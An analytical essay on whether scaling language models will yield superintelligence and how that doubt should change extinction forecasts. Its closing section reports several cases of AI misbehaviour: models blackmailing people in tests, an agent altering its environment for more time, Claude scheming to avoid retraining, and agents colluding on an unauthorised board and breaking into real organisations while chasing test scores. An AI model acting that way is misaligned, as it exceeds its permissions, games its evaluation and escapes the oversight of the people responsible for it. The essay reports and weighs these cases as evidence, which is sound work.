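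METR, the nonprofit where Nikola Jurkovic works, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had METR evaluate in March 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put the doubling time of this length since 2024 at 89 days. METR lowered some recent values by up to 20% after a correction in March, and later estimates by others put the doubling time at about four months.

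METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so its chart can't show whether the newest models continue the trend. The measurements also require a model to succeed only half the time, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than most jobs do.

These results still weaken LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If a model wrote 100,000 pieces of text during a 16-hour task and could never recover from an error, it would need an error rate below about one in 140,000 pieces to succeed half the time. It's more plausible that the model makes many errors and fixes most of them.

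ARC-AGI-3 is the measurement closest to what Bouchard means by intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. It puts a model in small game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People solve all of the environments. The best model scored 0.5% in the spring, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

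| Measurement | Earlier result | Recent result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | No point on the scale marks superintelligence |
| METR's task length at 50% success | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Depends heavily on the software around the model |

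Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to connect every model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A sceptic could fairly attribute the extra 37 points to engineering around the model and not to scaling. But models had scored almost nothing on this test of learning unfamiliar rules six months earlier, and 62.7% is hard to reconcile with the view that they can only repeat what was in their training data.

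Together, the measurements are strong evidence against the claim that progress had stalled by 2025, but weaker evidence against the claim that it will stall before superintelligence, because a trend can continue for years and then stop.

### Which kind of scaling produced the gains

"Scaling" can mean more pretraining, more reinforcement learning, or more computation while answering. These have contributed unevenly to progress since 2024, so "scaling works" is too broad a conclusion to draw from this record.

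Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 still set a new high on Epoch's index, so the gain came from something other than a larger training run. This supports people who had expected diminishing returns from initial training, such as Ord, who wrote that this kind of scaling had "stalled". It also shows that diminishing returns from initial training need not lead to the slower progress they expected.

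Ord has tried to separate the effects of the other two kinds of scaling. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. When both used the same amount of reasoning text, the newer model did slightly better, which is the direct effect of reinforcement learning. Most of its improvement came from writing about 30 times more reasoning, which the older model could not have used productively. Ord found a similar pattern in later OpenAI models. o3 could match o1 with about a third as much text, and GPT-5 could match o3 with about a third of the text o3 needed.

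Better methods also let developers get more from the same computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training compute needed to match the early model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 each year. Ord's calculation of how much electricity a further scale-up needs leaves out such gains.

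Companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so outsiders can't confidently divide the gains of 2026 among these sources. The claim that scaling has stopped working was true of initial training at most, while saying that scaling works leaves out how much of the recent progress depended on new methods. A forecaster who extrapolates Epoch's index assumes that companies will keep finding such methods.

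If the most capable systems need very long reasoning for every task, a company could afford to run only a few copies at full strength, and an AI that escaped the company's control would need a lot of hardware to act quickly. This would reduce the danger somewhat, but the reduction might not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen quickly so far.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

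Newport called recursive self-improvement a sleight of hand. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors, most of them economists, have since expressed the idea as a measurable condition. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or computing power.

In their basic model, progress in algorithms depends on past progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI systems more capable, which helps the systems make further discoveries. The acceleration sustains itself if

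*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

*a* is the percentage by which the rate of new discoveries rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, not counting AI's help. *b* is the percentage by which that rate rises when AI capability rises 1%, and *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. With made-up values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.8 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, the sum *a* + *bc* is 0.9, and progress fizzles out unless people keep adding researchers and hardware. If *b* rises to 1.2, the sum is 1.1 and progress sustains itself. In most industries that economists have studied, from farming to computer chips, *a* is well below 1 because new ideas get harder to find.

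Cunningham and colleagues translated the condition into points on Epoch's index to check whether AI meets it now. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop isn't strong enough yet. But they think it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out it passing the threshold in the near future.

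The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, a gain of 9% per point would also compound to more than a threefold gain in research productivity every year, which seems high. The real gain per point may well be lower.

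The companies' own evidence is mixed. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, and that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. These findings are compatible. If writing code takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes that part instantaneous, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so research goes only about 1.7 times faster. Experiments also need computing power, however quickly the code is written.

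Current systems seem to be good at carrying out research that someone else has planned, but much worse at judging what is worth doing or whether a result is sound. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" for tasks of a few days, but people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

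Progress can continue below Cunningham's threshold, but it depends on people continuing to add money, chips and researchers, which they are doing at an enormous rate. Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion. AI might get better at improving AI without improving much at anything else, or a shortage of data or computing power might limit the process. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that would become infinite in finite time, a much stronger outcome than acceleration.

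Researchers now write about an intelligence explosion, a subject they once left to philosophers and forum writers. Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others published a paper on it in September 2026. Their reputations are a good reason to take the possibility seriously, and Pachocki has seen internal results that outsiders haven't. But Newport asked for a specific account of how today's systems would get there, and the measured loop strength of 9%, against a required 15%, is more relevant to that request than the researchers' reputations.

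### Results that would settle the dispute

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* names two results that should make people abandon the assumption that AGI is far off. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research. Both could happen soon. Going from 16-hour tasks to 80-hour tasks, or two working weeks, takes 2.3 doublings, which would take about nine months if task length keeps doubling every four months, as it has recently. Anthropic's extrapolation has AI completing tasks that take a person weeks in 2027.

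Neither result would convince a sceptic unless someone other than the developer measured it. METR would need a set of much longer tasks, which are expensive to make because skilled people have to complete them first. Anthropic's 26% doesn't mean Claude is halfway to RAND's threshold, because "leading" a piece of work under supervision isn't the same as automating it. A better measure would be how much faster the whole field improves for the same spending, which would require companies to publish what they spend. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would need, including how companies divide their research budgets between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

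A fairly simple test could show Ord's argument to be wrong. If new models keep improving at his rate, needing ten times as much reinforcement learning to cut the text they use to a third, he is right about the cost and companies will run out of money for it. If models improve much faster than that at a fixed answer length, someone has found a cheaper method.

LeCun's and Marcus's claims are harder to test. Both say that scaling alone won't be enough, but no company scales a model without changing anything else. If a system built around a language model reached human level, each could say that it got there only because of something its developers had added, such as software tools, training on video or memory. Whether they were right would hardly matter to a forecast of extinction, since the system would be just as dangerous.

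An AI that ran most of a laboratory's research for months, with outsiders checking, would settle whether such systems are possible. Several years of failure to build one would lower the estimated chance of extinction by 2030 or 2036, the dates in the most alarming forecasts, but would change a forecast for 2100 much less.

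## How forecasters of extinction state their doubt about scaling

The best-known forecasters of extinction don't claim to know that scaling today's language models will produce superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a claim meant to hold whichever method produces it. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon fear the systems that today's models may help to build. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, thinks language models will never produce superintelligence, which makes him more pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks its panel for one set of odds if progress is slow and another if it is rapid.

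### A claim that leaves the method open

In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "it isn't clear" whether large language models (LLMs) could do so. They recall that people used to say a language model could only think in a single pass, but models now write long chains of reasoning and then review and extend them. They expect researchers to keep working on whatever obstacles remain. If language models do fall short, they write, "other approaches may achieve superintelligence soon". They discuss language models mainly because that is the approach that currently works.

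Yudkowsky and Soares attach no probability to either statement. They think they can do without one, for a reason they give in their book's introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". A hard call is a prediction that small changes in the world could overturn, such as the date of an invention. An easy call is a prediction about where things end up, whatever path they take. For example, nobody can say which lottery numbers will come up, but it is safe to predict that your ticket will lose. An ice cube in a cup of water will melt, though nobody can follow its molecules, and the chess program Stockfish will beat you with moves you can't foresee. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, counts the lottery example among the book's strong passages.

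Yudkowsky and Soares consider it hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive, what method will produce it and how it would kill people, but easy to predict that everyone dies. They also consider it fairly easy to predict that someone will eventually build any technology the laws of physics allow. *Book Review*, a long summary that quotes their introduction, includes their admission that they don't know "even whether we have ten years left".

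The distinction protects their main claim from doubts about scaling, since the claim is conditional. It is less clear that the outcome is an easy call, because people have watched many ice cubes melt and Stockfish win many games, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. The reviewer in *Book Review* agrees with most of the argument but would put "probably" before "dies".

The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also covers only systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques". The book's argument that developers can't choose an AI's aims applies to language models and to any other system that developers grow by training. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on which training method they use, but it might not apply to a method that let engineers write the aims in directly.

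Because the book leaves the method open, it also gives no dates. In October 2026, Soares forecast a better than even chance that "we don't have a decade", which is a hard call by the book's own standard.

### Fear of what today's models might build

Hubinger distinguished present from future systems in the post that gave his forecast of more than 10%. He wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", NDTV reports. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He thought the worst current models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The same article paraphrases Hubinger as saying that current models are not an extinction threat, which is a stronger claim than his statement that the risk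 is "low".

Neither man said that scaling would be enough. Their fear depends instead on language models becoming good enough at AI research to speed up the search for something better, which might not be a language model at all. So the question becomes how good an AI must be before it can improve on itself, rather than how far language models can go. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know that either. In the passages that *Book Review* quotes, they say that such an AI may have to be smarter than a human, or that many less capable ones running for a long time may be enough. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough measure, AI self-improvement can't yet sustain itself.

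Hubinger's remark about "low risk from present models" is less reassuring than it may sound. It applies only to the models that existed in September 2026, and the ten years in his forecast will include many generations of models.

Coxon's dates are more alarming than Hubinger's, but he worded them more loosely. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already". *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview with the philosopher, lists forecasting "could" instead of "will" as a common error. "Could" fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% chance, so Coxon's statements are consistent with Hubinger's figure and with much lower or higher ones.

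### Byrnes's expectation of a different method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, researches AGI safety at the Astera Institute. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, the podcast host Liron Shapira asked for his p(doom). Byrnes said that if he had to pick a number, it would be 90%. He said he was more pessimistic than Shapira "because of this paradigm shift that I'm expecting".

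Byrnes calls the system he expects "brain-like AGI". It would learn as people do, from a few hours of practice rather than millions of examples, and would keep learning as it worked. His main evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. Its design is simple enough to fit in our genome, and, without modification, it allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how that design works, but many people are trying to find out.

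Byrnes thinks language models have weaknesses that further development won't remove, and that these show most when the models work far from anything in their training data. He used to say that they would plateau, but he dropped the word because chess programs also keep getting better at chess. He now says only that language models will never match a brain in certain respects. When Shapira pointed out that models could already do tasks lasting many hours, Byrnes said he had never had a strong view about this, but supposed he would have been surprised. This counts somewhat against his doubts. His revised claim is also harder to test than the prediction of a plateau, because he can always point to abilities that models still lack.

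In a discussion below the interview, a reader asked why a company couldn't have a million copies of a future Claude each gather a week's experience, then train the next model on it. Byrnes expects that the model would make mistakes, learn them through training, and build further mistakes on them, getting "dumber and dumber" over time. Another reader replied that this needn't happen if the copies did real work and checked it with experiments or human reviewers. The reply seems right for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and companies already train on the results. Byrnes's objection is stronger in fields where checking an idea takes years.

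He fears the new method more than language models, which learn most of their behavior by imitating human writing. He thinks this imitation accounts for much of their apparent good nature. A brain-like system would instead learn by pursuing rewards and planning ahead, and he expects this to produce "a ruthless sociopath" unless somebody finds the right rewards. He thinks a solution exists, since human brains work in a similar way and most people care about others. He is trying to work out how that care arises.

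Byrnes's other reason is that the change could be sudden and need little hardware. He has guessed that training a human-level system might take about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card. He expects the new method to go from looking irrelevant to being used to reach superintelligence within two years. The hardware guess is the more doubtful of the two. One reader pointed out that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would take up 100 terabytes. That is about 3,000 times the memory of a good gaming card.

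Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety treat language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says they agree when asked directly that methods might change, but answer every other question as if they won't. One researcher he criticised replied that he didn't feel strongly that language models would reach superintelligence, and that his forecasts didn't depend much on it. Byrnes's complaint is still a useful check on stated doubt, because a forecaster who really doubts scaling should have a different answer for the case where it fails.

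### Separate odds for slow and rapid progress

FRI's panel of AI experts and superforecasters did give different answers for different worlds. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the 2022 tournament's scale, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The panelists had to answer once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), were:

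| AI causes a catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts are for catastrophe, and most catastrophes of this size would leave billions of people alive. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If that proportion still held, the last row would imply extinction probabilities of about 0.5% and 2.5%.

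The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

The scenarios describe the pace of progress but not the method behind it. If scaling failed and a new paradigm found in 2028 quickly led to superhuman AI, the world would still match the rapid scenario. Scaling could also work slowly, perhaps because companies ran short of electricity. So the gap between 2% and 10% measures how much the experts think speed matters, which is related to doubt about scaling but isn't the same thing.

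A reader who wants a single figure from the table also needs the probability of each scenario. FRI had earlier reported that its panel gave a 28% chance of slow progress. A critic objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel, that FRI had instead asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will fall midway between slow and moderate might expect the panel to split evenly, and so answer 50% for each. According to the critic, FRI agreed to word the result more carefully.

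The critic also thought the slow scenario was already close to AGI, which made it a strange choice for the pessimistic end. A member of the panel's team answered that "best match" also covers worlds with slower progress than the scenario describes. On that reading, the experts' answer of 2% applies to a group of futures that includes a complete stall.

If we treat the two medians as one person's forecasts, moving 10 percentage points of probability from rapid to slow progress lowers the 2100 figure by 0.8 points, whatever the starting weights.

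### What the doubt does to a forecast

A simple formula shows how much a doubt about scaling should change a forecast of extinction. It needs four probabilities:

- *s*, that scaling up language models is enough to produce superintelligence
- *a*, that someone builds superintelligence by the horizon if scaling is enough
- *b*, that someone builds it by the horizon if scaling is not enough
- *d*, that everyone dies by the horizon if someone builds it

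Then

P(extinction) = *d* × [*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*]

The part in square brackets is the chance that someone builds superintelligence at all. The formula leaves out the small chance that weaker AI kills everyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving within twenty years if scaling is enough, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If she thinks scaling is as likely as not to be enough, her overall chance of superintelligence is 55%. If she then reads the sceptics and lowers her confidence in scaling to 20%, the overall chance falls to 40%. She has lost more than half her confidence in scaling, but her forecast of extinction has fallen by only 27%. If she thinks superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing extinction, her forecast goes from 11% to 8%. If she puts that chance at 90%, her forecast goes from about 50% to 36%.

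The forecast changes in proportion to *d*. Lowering *d* from 0.9 to 0.2 divides the forecast by 4.5, whatever the forecaster thinks about scaling. Public estimates of *d* range from a few percent or less to nearly 100%, so two people who agree completely about scaling can still give very different forecasts.

The effect of *s* depends on the gap between *a* and *b*, and that gap changes with the horizon:

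| Horizon | *a* | *b* | Chance of superintelligence, *s* = 0.5 | Chance of superintelligence, *s* = 0.2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 0.40 | 0.03 | 21.5% | 10.4% | 52% |
| Twenty years | 0.80 | 0.30 | 55% | 40% | 27% |
| End of the century | 0.95 | 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 3% |

These numbers are also invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. Four years is hardly enough time to find and develop another method, so nearly all the risk comes from scaling, and someone who doubts scaling should cut her forecast sharply. Over a long enough period, somebody will probably find a method that works, so *b* approaches *a* and it no longer matters whether that method was scaling. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that people eventually build whatever physics allows, which amounts to saying that *a* and *b* both approach 1.

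Doubts about scaling therefore affect Nikola Jurkovic's forecast of about 50% by the end of 2030 more than most, and affect forecasts for 2100, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, less than most. Someone who thinks no approach will produce superintelligence for centuries can reject both forecasts, but she has to argue that *b* is small. Arguing that language models won't lead to superintelligence isn't enough to show that.

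### When the danger depends on the method

The formula uses the same *d* for every method. Byrnes wouldn't accept this, since he thinks a brain-like system would be much more dangerous than a language model of similar ability. With *d*₁ for language models and *d*₂ for other methods, the formula becomes

P(extinction) = *s* × *a* × *d*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *b* × *d*₂

If *a* stays at 0.8 and *b* at 0.3, but *d*₁ is 0.2 and *d*₂ is 0.9, the chance of extinction is 21.5% at *s* = 0.5 and 24.8% at *s* = 0.2. Lower confidence in scaling now raises the forecast. This happens whenever *b* × *d*₂ is greater than *a* × *d*₁. With these values of *a* and *b*, the other method must be more than about 2.7 times as dangerous as scaling.

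The danger could also be lower if scaling fails, because people may have more time to study alignment and agree on rules, and whatever comes next might be easier to control. With *d*₁ = 0.4 and *d*₂ = 0.2, lowering *s* from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the forecast from 19% to about 11%, a larger drop than if the danger were the same in both cases.

FRI's panel seems to lean towards this second view. Its forecasts for slow and rapid progress still differ by a factor of five by 2100, though they should be close by then if slow progress only postponed the danger. Some experts may think that slow progress before 2030 means slow progress long afterwards. Others probably think that AI will be safer if it arrives later. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

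They and Byrnes may not really disagree here, since he also thinks speed is dangerous. He expects the rapid progress to come after scaling has failed. The extra time would help only if people used it to prepare for a method that still looked unimportant.

The choice between *d*₁ and *d*₂ also affects what governments should do. MIRI's proposed treaty would start monitoring a training run at 10²² arithmetic operations. A gaming card performs about 10¹⁴ a second, so around a hundred of them would reach that level in two weeks. If Byrnes is right about how little hardware the new method needs, inspectors of chips and data centres would mostly miss it. The treaty's limits on research would matter more, but Byrnes thinks regulators have little hope of stopping people who experiment with small models and publish their results. If he is wrong about the hardware, the treaty would work about as well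 against a new method as against language models.

### How soon a new paradigm could arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common view among people who doubt scaling that *b* is obviously small for the next decade or so. He grants for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how new the new paradigm would have to be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. He says Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say the mistake lies in language models and the transformer, the 2017 network design behind them. The question is then how long another advance the size of the transformer would take.

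Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it should be expected to go on. Suppose *T* years have passed since the last advance, and nothing tells us whether we are early or late in the wait for the next one. Then the fraction of the wait that has already passed, *f*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The whole wait is *T*/*f* years, and it ends within the next *t* years if *f* is at least *T*/(*t* + *T*). The chance of that is

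P(next advance within *t* years) = 1 − *T*/(*t* + *T*) = *t*/(*t* + *T*)

The chance of another advance is 50% within a period as long as the time since the last comparable one, and 25% within a third of that period. Alexander was writing nine years after the transformer, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a breakthrough of this size should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

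The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on which advance counts as the last one. These are the results for other dates on his own list:

| Last advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Training on human feedback, chatbots (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
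| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander chooses 2017 and 2010 because the sceptics he names want to go back to those steps. Someone who thinks the whole approach of training networks on data is mistaken would have to use 1967 or earlier, which would give a much longer wait.

The rule also has a mixed record on his own dates. In 1970, three years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a 50% chance of another advance by 1973. The next one on his list came in 2010, and the rule gave only a 7% chance of so long a wait. One bad miss doesn't refute the rule, since 7% events happen, but it shows the limits of using a single number, *T*, and no information about AI.

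The rule also assumes that the present is a random moment in the wait for the next paradigm. This is doubtful because people mostly ask about the next paradigm just after the last one has succeeded, when *T* is small, so the rule will tend to predict another success soon.

Alexander answers two other objections. One is that the easy discoveries come first, so each advance should take longer than the last. He replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which roughly cancels this out. Because AI has gained them unusually fast, he expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule predicts. The other is that a new method takes years to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computing power ready.

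The result depends heavily on his assumption about the delay. With *T* = 9, the rule gives a 53% chance of a new advance within ten years. If the advance then takes five years to develop, it must arrive in the first five to be ready in time, and the chance falls to 36%. The advance might also be another partial step. If half of such advances are enough for superintelligence, the 36% becomes 18%, plus some chance that a second one arrives in time.

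Alexander also argues, without using the rule, that companies don't look hard for new paradigms while the old one still turns computing power into better results. If it stops doing so, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the ideas they already have, after which progress resumes. Recent events partly support him. When larger pretraining runs began to bring smaller improvements, companies turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and the best models kept improving at least as fast. But those methods build on the same kind of network, so they are a poor test of how quickly companies could replace it. His own list also has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010, though researchers had plenty of ideas to try in that time.

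Readers of Byrnes's work have given other estimates. One saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's basic algorithm, and called the possible failure of language models "a big sigh of relief". Another noted that a training run using as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime now costs roughly $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years, so many more people can afford to try new methods at that scale. He didn't think this alone justified more than about 25% within ten years.

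A value of *b* between 0.1 and 0.5 for the next decade therefore seems defensible, and the choice matters much more for some forecasts than for others. Soares's forecast of "more than 50%" within ten years requires about a 53% chance of superintelligence, if superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.25, he needs *s*, the probability that scaling is enough, to be at least 0.5. With *b* = 0.1 he needs about 0.6, and with *b* = 0.5 only about 0.1.

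Hubinger's forecast of "more than 10%" requires much less confidence in scaling. If superintelligence were 50% likely to kill everyone, the forecast would require a more than 20% chance that someone builds it within the decade. If *b*, the chance that someone builds it in that time when scaling is not enough, is 0.25, this condition is met even if scaling is certain to fail. If *b* is 0.1, a 15% chance that scaling is enough would meet it.

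## Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone

People who agree about when superintelligence will arrive can still differ by a factor of thirty in the probability they give that it would kill everyone. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He listed the ways disaster might not happen and gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, disputed nearly all of the list.

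The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. The middle column below excludes that possibility to show what he thinks would happen if someone did build it. The right-hand column uses invented numbers for a forecaster who thinks one failure makes the next more likely.

| How disaster might not happen | Blogger's estimate | If failures go together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training gives the AI acceptable aims | 70% | 70% |
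| Better alignment methods fix the aims | 70% | 30% |
| People see a near miss, shut the AIs down and ban them | 60% | 30% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 5% |
| **Remaining chance of disaster** | **2.9%** | **14%** |

Harms accuses the blogger of the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone who splits an event into enough steps, and gives each a moderate probability, can make almost anything look unlikely. The same method can also make extinction look likely. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, it has a 63% chance of dying out within that century, though nobody has a good reason for choosing 99%.

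The criticism is fair for the first two rows. If ordinary training fails to give an AI acceptable aims, the problem is harder than people had hoped, so better methods are also more likely to fail. Lowering the second row alone to 30% raises the estimate from 2.9% to 6.7%, and lowering the last two rows as well raises it to 14%. But rejecting the blogger's optimism doesn't make extinction nearly certain, because that would require every way of avoiding it to be very unlikely.

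### Whether training leaves harmful aims

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use birth control. Kraus objects that no engineer paused evolution to check its progress, devise test cases and make changes. AI companies can do all of this, and they also have to sell useful products and obey the law.

Harms agrees that this difference matters and offers some hope. But he argues that designers can only train for situations they foresee, and that evolution failed because it could not prepare people for condoms. He imagines a person who uploads her mind to a computer and then edits it until all she wants is to do accounting. Almost nothing in a language model's training shows how it should treat such a being, and a superintelligence would face many questions like this. His reply shows that training can't cover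 everything, but not that the gaps would be lethal. People who grew up before the internet had to work out how to behave on it, and most did so without becoming dangerous. An AI with roughly decent aims might also cope with unfamiliar cases, so the argument still depends on the aims being badly wrong to begin with.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), gives a reason to think a superintelligence's values wouldn't be alien. The most capable models learn from human writing, and when they have acted against people's interests, their motives have not been alien. For example, chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps people chatting. She also notes that Yudkowsky was already predicting alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's aims by hand. If he reaches the same conclusion either way, it can't rest on the fact that developers now train their systems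 instead.

Harms thinks today's models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm when they misbehave. He also distrusts the training method that critics rely on, in which people compare a model's answers and developers reward it for giving the kind those people prefer, because this rewards telling people what they want to hear. If slaveholders had trained a model this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. Companies have since moved partly to written principles, with another AI judging how well the model follows them, but somebody still has to write the principles correctly.

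His best argument is that a model may carry dangerous lessons over from training along with good ones. Optimists hope that a model trained to respect people in conversation will still respect them when it runs a company or controls a robot. But in most training tasks, a model that runs out of time or computing power is more likely to fail. If lessons carry over that well, the model may also learn to want resources and avoid interruption. Optimists therefore need a reason to expect the good lessons to carry over more reliably than the dangerous ones.

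Some critics doubt that a superintelligence would have aims at all. Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2025) distinguishes predicting the world from steering it. The reviewer compares language models to Google Maps, which can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic, and says they "have no ability to act in the world". That claim was already doubtful in 2025 and is plainly wrong now. The reviewer also claims that programmers write the parts of an AI agent that plan and act, but companies now train models directly on long tasks, so much of the planning comes from training too.

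The reviewer for The Argument raises a better version of the question, which is whether someone could build a system that answers questions superhumanly well and has no long-term goals beyond that. Yudkowsky and Soares assume this is impossible in the near future, and she thinks they barely argue for that assumption. Harms replies that a sufficiently capable question-answerer would also be dangerous, but he gives little support for this claim. He is more convincing when he says the industry isn't heading toward such a system, and a harmless question-answerer won't protect anyone if companies build something else.

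### What models did in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, both sides argued mostly from analogies. They can now observe some behaviour in existing AI systems, though these are far weaker than a superintelligence.

By 2025, researchers had seen models blackmail people in tests. One research agent, Sakana's "AI Scientist", had altered its environment to give itself more time, and Claude had schemed to avoid training that would change its aims. Harms counts the last two as warning signs because the systems were gaining resources or avoiding interference on a small scale. Most of these cases were staged tests, and a model that misreads what its testers want can look much like one that is scheming.

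The incidents disclosed in 2026 are harder to dismiss because they affected real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR found in an August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

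METR's finding about motive supports both sides. The agents pursued a stand-in for the task their developers had set, as Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted, and went far beyond what anyone had permitted in doing so. But their aim was narrow and easy to understand, nothing suggests that they wanted to take over anything or harm people, and they were caught.

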